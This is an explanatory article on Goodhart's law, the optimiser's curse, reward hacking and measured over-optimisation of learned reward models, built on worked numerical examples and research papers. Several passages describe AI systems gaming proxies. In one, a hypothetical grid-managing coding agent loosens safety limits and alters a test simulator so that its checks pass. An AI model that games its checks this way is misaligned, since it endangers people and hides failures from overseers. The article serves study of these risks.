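The fraction v/(v + e) is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of true value from score. It equals the covariance of the two, v, divided by the variance of the score, v + e. If the true values and errors are normally distributed, the line gives the exact average true value at each score. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the overall average. When the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the true values, the fraction is 1/10. The highest of 1,000 scores then averages 10.3, but the true value behind it averages only 1.0.

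### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

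The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, because errors then have less influence on which one is chosen. The original paper exaggerated how quickly the disappointment shrinks as the gap between options widens, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. If the true values are spaced one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

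Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected of such an option beforehand, as the shrinkage formula does. If those expectations are right, the average disappointment falls to zero.

Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a company's projects are worth 5 million on average, with a variance of 4. A rough estimate puts project A at 12 million, with an error variance of 12, while a careful estimate puts project B at 9 million, with an error variance of 1. The shrunken estimates are 5 + 7 × 4/16 = 6.75 million for A and 5 + 4 × 4/5 = 8.2 million for B. The company should choose B, although A has the higher original estimate.

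### One faulty output in a thousand

Other errors make a stronger search harmful. Suppose a reward model scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right, and their true values are standard normal. The remaining output, which might be a summary that exploits a quirk of the reward model, scores 10 but is worth −1. An ordinary output practically never scores 10, so a faulty one is selected whenever the policy draws it.

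| n | Chance of drawing a faulty output | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −1.0 |

For n = 1,000, the policy draws no faulty output 36.8% of the time, and the winner is then worth 3.24 on average. The other 63.2% of the time, the winner is worth −1. The overall average is 0.368 × 3.24 − 0.632 × 1, or about 0.6. The best n is about 100. With 10,000 draws, the winner is worth less than an output picked at random, which averages about zero.

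Ordinary quality checks could easily miss the problem. A developer who inspects 100 random outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no faulty ones. The correlation between score and true value is 0.94 over all outputs (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). In the noisy example, the correlation was only 0.71, yet a stronger search always helped.

The scores alone give reason to suspect error. Their standard deviation is about 1.05, so if they were normally distributed, 5.91 nats could raise the average by at most 3.6, but the best of 1,000 averages 7.5. Mroueh shows that larger gains are possible when very high scores are more common than in a normal distribution. Here, all the additional gain comes from faulty outputs.

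Yudkowsky's measure gives different results depending on whether outputs are ranked by score or by true value. A faulty output in the top 1/1,000 by score counts as 10 bits of optimisation, but the same output counts as 0.25 bits by true value, because about 84% of outputs are at least as good.

### Why the tail of the error matters

The tail of a distribution describes how common its extreme values are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the tail of the error affects a search. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, keep only the candidates with the highest measured values, and ask whether the measure and the goal are still correlated among these candidates.

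Under one definition of the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between the score and the true goal falls to zero among the top candidates, so further selection is useless. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative and further selection does harm.

Comparing a candidate worth 1 with a candidate worth 0 shows why the tail matters. To reach a score of 6, the better candidate needs an error of at least 5 and the worse one needs an error of at least 6. The table shows how many times as likely the better candidate is to reach various scores, for errors with three kinds of tail. A normal tail thins out fastest. An exponential tail thins out by the same factor with each unit increase in error. In this power-law tail, the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³.

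| Score to reach | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 290 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 108,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

As the score needed for selection rises, the better candidate's advantage keeps growing if errors are normal, stays the same if they are exponential, and almost disappears if they follow a power law. In the power-law case, the worse candidate needs a slightly larger error to reach a very high score, but that error is nearly as likely as the one the better candidate needs.

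El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems follow this pattern. When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation among the top candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal value rises to a plateau, the weak form. With a power-law error, the average goal value rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates, the strong form.

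If very good candidates are common enough that the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the error, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates approaches 1. A very high score then usually indicates a very good candidate.

In all these results the error is independent of the goal, which limits the harm. A better candidate is then at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Choosing by score therefore cannot give a lower average true value than choosing at random, however heavy the tail. At worst, it wastes the effort of the search and loses gains that a weaker search would have kept.

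In the previous example, choosing the top score could do worse than choosing at random because the errors depended on the outputs' value, with the largest errors belonging to outputs worth −1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that errors of this kind can make the average goal value of the selected candidates fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. In their worst case, the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse candidates. The average and variance of the errors are therefore not enough to show that a strong search is safe.

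A guaranteed limit on the error would prevent large losses. If no score is wrong by more than 0.5, the winner's true value is at most 1 below the best available, because at worst the winner is overrated by 0.5 and the best candidate is underrated by 0.5. Designers rarely have such a guarantee for every output a policy could produce.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough stopping rule of keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal before selection. By their figures, this means keeping about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and at least 14% at 0.99. The rule is often too cautious. With one faulty output in 1,000, it would keep the top 35%, although choosing the best of 100 gave much better results. With normally distributed errors, there is no reason to stop at all. In one of their own cases, where the goal and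 the error both have power-law tails, the harm begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in 4 million, whereas the rule would stop at one in 256.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People more often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, the idea that people corrupt the social indicators used to make decisions about them, is arguably older.

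These sayings describe several different processes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which can also occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score selects for noise as well as for the goal. In the example with two normal distributions, the best of 1,000 outputs scored 4.58 but was worth 2.29. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. They are right about the gap between raw score and true value, but shrinking the score toward the mean can correct what we expect the true value to be.

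In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to conditions where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. For example, wind-speed instruments may read too low in winds faster than they were designed for, so a rule that predicts damage from measured wind speed could be accurate in ordinary weather and fail in the worst storms. The robot with 9 cm legs is another example, since its designers had fitted a straight line to legs of 3 to 5 cm.

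Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a relationship changes it. An engineer might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but a large number of windmills slows the wind and makes the model wrong, even if it was accurate before they were built.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated similar feedback in a program that recommends content to a user. The user's stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, while the setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal. The researchers built the feedback into the simulation, and they do not claim that their result proves the same failure happens in real recommendation systems.

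Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the story, the reward left India with more cobras than before.

Best-of-n can produce regressional and extremal effects by itself, because both need only selection. Causal effects require someone to act on the system, and adversarial effects require someone else to respond.

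### Whether unbiased errors are enough for harm

In *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital article on AI alignment, Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. Let V be what people truly value and U the proxy that an AI system maximises. He argues that a powerful search for high U will select for places where U exceeds V, even if U is "locally an unbiased estimator of V". This can happen without hostile intent, because an upward error is unusually likely where U is very high, and a stronger search examines more of those places.

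In the example with independent normal noise, unbiased errors were enough to make the highest score overstate the true value, but the true value still rose with n, so such errors alone don't make selection harmful. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, crediting Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that when two normally distributed quantities are positively correlated, choosing the highest value of one is the best way to get a high value of the other. He adds that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems supply some of them.

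Unbiased errors can do harm when they are larger for bad options, as another of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Ten actions have unbiased estimates. Five are worth 10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 2, and five are worth −20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good actions is usually about 12, and there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one bad action has a higher estimate. Choosing the highest estimate therefore gives an average value of about −17, whereas choosing at random gives −5.

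The scores in these examples are unbiased in the sense that, among options with the same true value, they average out to that value. In a stronger sense, scores are unbiased if the true values of all options with a given score average out to that score. If that holds and the options are independent, the option with the highest score is worth its score on average, so there is no curse. Shrinkage turns scores that are unbiased in the first sense into scores that are unbiased in the second. For the faulty outputs, it would change a score of 10 to −1.

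Yudkowsky objects that this remedy requires correct expectations about the options and correct estimates of how noisy the scores are. A search over a very large space would tend to find options where either is badly wrong. For example, a developer who has never seen a faulty output has no reason to lower a score of 10 to −1.

Designers could instead have the AI system treat U as an uncertain estimate of what people value and keep learning. Yudkowsky replies that they would still have to define what the system is estimating, and he calls that definition T. Learning brings U closer to T but does not reduce any difference between T and V.

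His example is a system whose designers define human values in terms of human brains. While it knows little about brains, it treats a person shouting "stop" as useful evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in detail and correctly concludes that, under the faulty definition, T means feeding people heroin. It then has nothing more to learn about T from people's protests. Shrinkage would not help either, because the system's estimate of T is accurate.

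## What happens when the objective leaves something out

Leaving something out of an objective causes systematic errors, whereas random errors push some scores up and others down. For example, if an objective gives no weight to river pollution, it overrates every plan that pollutes the river, and measuring the other goals more carefully won't correct this.

### A shared budget drains whatever the proxy omits

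*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, such as factory output and the cleanliness of a river. A person values all of them, so raising any attribute while the others stay the same makes the world better. But resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up. The person gives a robot a proxy that rewards some attributes and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

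Suppose a town cares about two scores, factory output x and river cleanliness y, and its resources limit x + y to 4. Either score can be negative. The town values the result at 2 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each extra point of output or cleanliness is worth half as much as the one before. The robot's proxy for this value is x alone.

| Output x (the proxy) | River y | Worth to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
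| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The first two points of output help, because the town began with a very clean river and little output. After that, each extra point harms the river more than the added output is worth, but the robot keeps raising output until the river is as dirty as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in their model, whenever the search settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

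The harm depends on how low the river can fall. If it could never fall below 0, the town would end up exactly as well off as it began. The paper's main theorem is that the final worth falls below any given value, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy if, for any level of worth, the feasible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set.

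Among the states worth at least −2, one has the highest output. From that state, the robot can still raise output a little by taking more from the river. The new state has higher output than any state worth at least −2, so it must be worth less than −2. A robot that gets close enough to the maximum output must therefore end up in a state worth less than −2. The same proof works for any value in place of −2.

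The theorem needs diminishing returns, or resources that become harder to convert from one use to another. If the town valued the result at x + y, an output of 1,000 with a river at −996 would be worth 4, the same as 2 of each, and the town would lose nothing by draining the river.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the second possibility with a recommender system. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each, none of the other two, and a total of 14.1. In their calculations, utility rose at first and later fell, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

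The model leaves out cases where the omitted goal helps the stated one. If a clean river attracted workers to the factory, a robot optimising only for output would have a reason to protect the river.

### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If there is no such pair, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, even if the proxy leaves something out.

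Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns the sum of the rooms' rewards.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

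The proxy in the first row omits the kitchen, and it is safe only because the robot has just eight options. It stops being safe if the robot can also choose among them at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

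This happens because expected reward is linear. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there (its visit counts). When policies can vary continuously, so can the visit counts, and if two reward functions really differ, some change in the counts raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the resulting theorem, which applies when the set of policies contains an open region. A proxy that never misleads must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant.

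Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies removes the problem, but restricting it to policies that already score well on the proxy does not. The 2026 paper adds an exception to the original theorem on finite lists. If all the policies' visit counts lie on one line, as when the robot chooses only how often to clean the kitchen, any non-constant proxy ranks them either correctly or in exactly the reverse order.

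A proxy that fails this test may still do no harm in practice. One badly ranked pair is enough to fail, even if no training run would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through, but they call it conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a related point about definitions: a proxy can lead to less than the best true reward without causing reward hacking.

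### Why true reward can rise and then fall

A geometric picture helps show when training is likely to reach the badly ranked policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the angle between two directions measures how much their reward functions differ.

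Suppose a call-centre program handles two equally common kinds of caller: those with questions and those who ask to speak to a person. It fully answers a share x of the questions and refuses a share y of the requests for a person. Both x and y range from 0 to 1, so the possible policies form a square. The company's proxy reward is 2x + y, which is higher when more calls are handled without staff. Refusals make customers worse off, so the true reward is 2x − y. The program starts by acting at random, then always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

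| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the side of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first x rises twice as fast as y, and the better answers outweigh the extra refusals. Once the program answers every question in full, x cannot rise further. The program can then raise the proxy only by refusing more requests, so the true reward falls.

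The two reward directions are 53° apart. Whenever this angle is below 90°, the first stretch of the route from a starting point inside the shape improves the true reward. The true reward can start to fall when the route hits a side and has to slide along it, but only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that side, which is 27° here. Each new side turns the route further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of a fall grows as the search continues.

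Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments, including grids, decision trees and randomly generated problems. They drew pairs of random reward functions and mixed each pair in different proportions to make proxies ranging from close copies of the true reward to nearly unrelated ones. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The drop was larger when the proxy was less similar to the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to rewards far in the future. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often carefully designed objectives fail.

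The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Suppose a designer does not know the true reward but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the call-centre example, that length is 2.24 and sin 53° is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance until the program reaches the side of the square, and only 1 afterwards. Since 1 is below the threshold, the rule stops the program at the side, where the true reward is 1.25.

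This caution can mean missing an improvement in the true reward. For example, a true reward of 0.4x + 2.2y is also 53° from the proxy, but on the other side of it, and continuing to the end would raise its value from 2.05 to 2.6. The rule does not identify which reward is the true one, so it guards against the worst case.

The early-stopping rule prevented the drop in every experiment. The average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in grids with a cliff. Half the runs in random environments lost almost nothing, so a minority of large losses accounts for most of that 10%. The guarantee also depends on θ, and the rule may stop too late if the true reward is further from the proxy than the designer believes.

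### What counts as catastrophic

A drop from 1.25 to 1 is disappointing but not disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study when a flawed objective leads to something much worse. They focus on objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Such an objective can reward a system for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it. An objective that scores actions directly, for example by how well they imitate a person's, can reward only what people already know how to do.

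Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot running such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best a designer can expect when a perfectly capable agent maximises an objective that contains no such information, such as a randomly initialised network that turns camera images into rewards. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to produce whatever images that network scores highly.

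Marklund and colleagues think the primordial value is usually close to zero and the contemporary value much higher, on a scale where true rewards run from −1 to 1. They set a safety threshold between the two and call expected performance below it catastrophic.

For example, a coding agent might manage the software for an energy grid, with the number of outages and the results of simulated tests as the proxy for good performance. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the limits and pass the tests by altering the simulator, but this would put the whole grid at risk of a blackout. An incompetent agent could not do this much damage, because it could hardly get a code change accepted.

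*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, refines the reference points. The "baseline value" is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The "orthogonal value" is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, defined using the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent's performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, as a fraction of the distance between them. A robot that breaks a vase performs only slightly below the baseline.

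They calculate both values for a grid of 48 × 48 squares, where people move gradually towards a square they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an expected value of 3.9 would be halfway to a full catastrophe. Their more intuitive example is a city that players have built in the computer game Minecraft. If every block in the world changed at random, the city would disappear. That would be a catastrophe for the players, but still better than a malicious agent building the city they would hate most. This definition provides a scale for catastrophe but doesn't measure its likelihood.

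### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that an agent that knows the environment and aims for that outcome can bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. D is the KL divergence between two yes/no events, one with probability V, the safety threshold, and the other with probability q, the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

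D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, this gives 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

A simple case explains the formula. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the rest are unsafe, and each outcome belongs to one of a million groups. In the real environment, the agent can reach the outcomes in only one group, and the designer doesn't know which group when writing the proxy. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. Raising the chance that this outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits, and the designer has to do this for each of the million groups.

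However, 2.33 million bits is only about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the size of a 50,000-word text file. A yes/no comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a designer who used only such comparisons would need at least 2.33 million of them, which would be expensive but possible. The bound is only a minimum, and a real designer might need far more, but at this attainability it does not show that a safe objective is out of reach.

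The result changes completely with p:

| Highest attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits | 0.3 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.33 trillion bits | 0.3 terabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 2.33 × 10¹⁸ bits | 290,000 terabytes |

The other term matters less unless it is extremely small. Reducing q from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.33 bits to about 9 bits.

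Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger total for their coding agent. They treat an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify. They argue that any one record is unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would have to list millions or billions of alternatives, and therefore provide millions or billions of terabytes.

That estimate needs more support than the paper gives it. Specifying one particular record may take terabytes, but the bound counts only the information needed to find any safe record. If one record in 100 were safe, that would take about 6.6 bits. Terabytes are necessary only if safe records are almost unimaginably rare. They might be, since a random arrangement of Minecraft blocks practically never contains a city, but the argument then depends on how rare safe records are, which the paper does not estimate.

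### Whether the objective can generalise

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Taken literally, this would mean that knowing a blackout on Monday is bad tells you nothing about a blackout on Tuesday, and reward models could not work if that were true.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the highest attainability of any cell. They argue that p may be just as small as before, because the similar outcomes within a cell tend to be attainable in the same environments.

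How much generalisation helps depends on that last step. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the chance of reaching the cell is also one in a million, and the proxy still needs at least 2.33 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes. A broad cell such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" contains many outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them in most environments.

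The second version still rules out using information about one cell to learn about another. But a designer who teaches a reward model that injuring people is bad gives it information about a huge number of otherwise different outcomes. This is the best reason to think learned objectives could be safe with far less information than the theorem requires.

But a learned objective has to be right about unusual outcomes as well as ordinary ones, because a powerful search may pick outcomes unlike anything in the training data, as with the 9 cm robot legs.

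### Goldilocks' Law

The bound applies to an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. Weaker agents can do better with the same proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation together beat the contemporary value. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

Their limited agent starts with equal probability on each of the policies that tie for best when nobody has any information. It then multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λf), where f is the policy's expected proxy reward and λ is the optimisation pressure, and rescales the results to add up to one. The probabilities stay equal at λ = 0 and concentrate on the policies with the highest expected proxy reward as λ grows.

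The proof of the law uses a proxy made of a small fraction k of the true reward plus independent random noise. When the optimisation pressure λ is close to zero, the average true value rises at a rate of k times the variance of the starting policies' true values. Suppose two policies look equally good beforehand, but are worth 0.7 and 0.3 in the real environment. The variance is 0.04, so with k = 0.1 the average true value starts at 0.5 and initially rises by 0.004 per unit of pressure.

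The gain can be tiny, and the law holds only if the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. It also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. Optimising a proxy that ranked the 0.3 policy higher would do harm from the first step. So a designer who already has a proxy can't use the law to decide whether to optimise it, or when to stop.

The theorem's assumption of a perfect maximiser matters because training usually stops well short of an optimum, and a model trained on a reward need not optimise for that reward when people use it. Marklund and colleagues accept that systems with frozen weights are "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective at deployment time". Some researchers worry that such systems will still behave as if they were, but the theorem does not address whether they will.

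### Whether designers can correct the objective in time

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Real designers can watch what a system does and change its objective. The bound comes largely from having to prepare for environments that will never occur, so a designer who can wait to see which environment occurs needs to provide much less information in advance.

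Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that, in their model, a person can gain value from the robot by regularly updating the proxy to reflect the current state of the world, even under pessimistic assumptions about how the robot behaves between updates. In the town example, officials who noticed the river at y = 1 could add it to the proxy and move back towards 2 of each. Karwowski and colleagues describe a similar procedure that obtains a better estimate of the true reward whenever their stopping rule would end training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the estimates eventually become accurate enough.

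Experience so far gives some support to this approach. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. They also note considerable disagreement about the danger, citing sceptics such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whose 2023 essay is titled *AI is easy to control*. Marklund and colleagues reply that designers can rule out any particular failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

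That reply is convincing for a fixed objective but less convincing for one that designers keep correcting, because designers need to deal only with the failures the system approaches. Correction works if they notice a failure before it becomes irreversible and can still change the system. Both conditions could fail with the grid agent. It would disable the test meant to reveal the danger by altering the simulator, and the first clear sign might be the blackout. A more capable agent would leave less time between the first sign and the damage, so there is good reason to worry more about misspecification as systems improve.

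These results do not show how likely a disaster is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that research on specification errors can establish particular ways of failing but cannot by itself establish how likely human extinction is. An argument that AI would cause extinction must also explain how the harm would spread and why people could neither stop it nor survive and recover. A grid-wide blackout could well be catastrophic by Marklund and colleagues' definition, but engineers might still be able to restore the power.

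## Measured over-optimisation of learned reward models

The losses in the robot, town and call-centre examples come from invented numbers. Researchers can measure such losses for a real reward model by optimising against it more and more strongly and checking the quality of the outputs at each stage.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early experiment of this kind with human judges. The researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then optimised several policies against it to different degrees and asked people to compare each policy's summaries with the ones that came with the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call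 it over-optimisation when the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls.

### A large reward model in place of people

Plotting a precise curve takes many human judgements, because the differences in quality are small and researchers have to measure them at many levels of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human judges with a second reward model.

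The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion weights, trained on human preferences, and treated its score as the true value of an answer. They called this the gold model. A policy with 1.2 billion weights wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the policy's answers against each proxy alone, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

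On average, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Individual prompts were much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n chose these answers:

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
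| 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer appeared among the first ten draws, and further search replaced it with worse ones. The proxy was small, with 12 million weights.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence K between the optimised policy and the original one. This is a natural scale because the most that selection can gain also grows with √K. They set the original policy's average reward to zero and found that two formulas fitted the average gold reward R well:

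best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β determines how quickly the losses grow.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, α/(2β), as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) with a height of β exp(α/β − 1).

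As an example with invented coefficients, suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, while reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

| K in nats | d | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.29 |
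| 55 | 7.4 | impractical | – | 1.48 |
| 100 | 10 | impractical | – | 1.39 |

The gain from best-of-n peaks at 4 nats and falls to zero by 16, while the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 55 nats and would reach zero only at about 400.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula had a weaker test, because they chose it after seeing the full curves. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very light optimisation. Alternatives without this fault predicted heavier optimisation less accurately.

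### What changes the size of the effect

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against, with β falling smoothly for both methods as proxy size increased. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, so β alone determined where the peak was. The exponential in the peak formula makes this position very sensitive to β. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and doubles its height. A small error in estimating β could therefore lead to a badly wrong prediction of how much training is safe.

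More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score after optimisation, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The policy with 6 billion weights started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only these two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

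The team attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from, because independent normal errors cannot cause it. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds markdown formatting and emojis to the list of features that policies exploit in this way. Extremal Goodhart is a plausible explanation, but the curves alone do not confirm it, since other errors that are worse for bad answers could produce the same shape.

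### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before that reward fell again. The larger divergence does not mean that reinforcement learning searched harder, because KL divergence counts every change in the policy's probabilities, including changes unrelated to reward.

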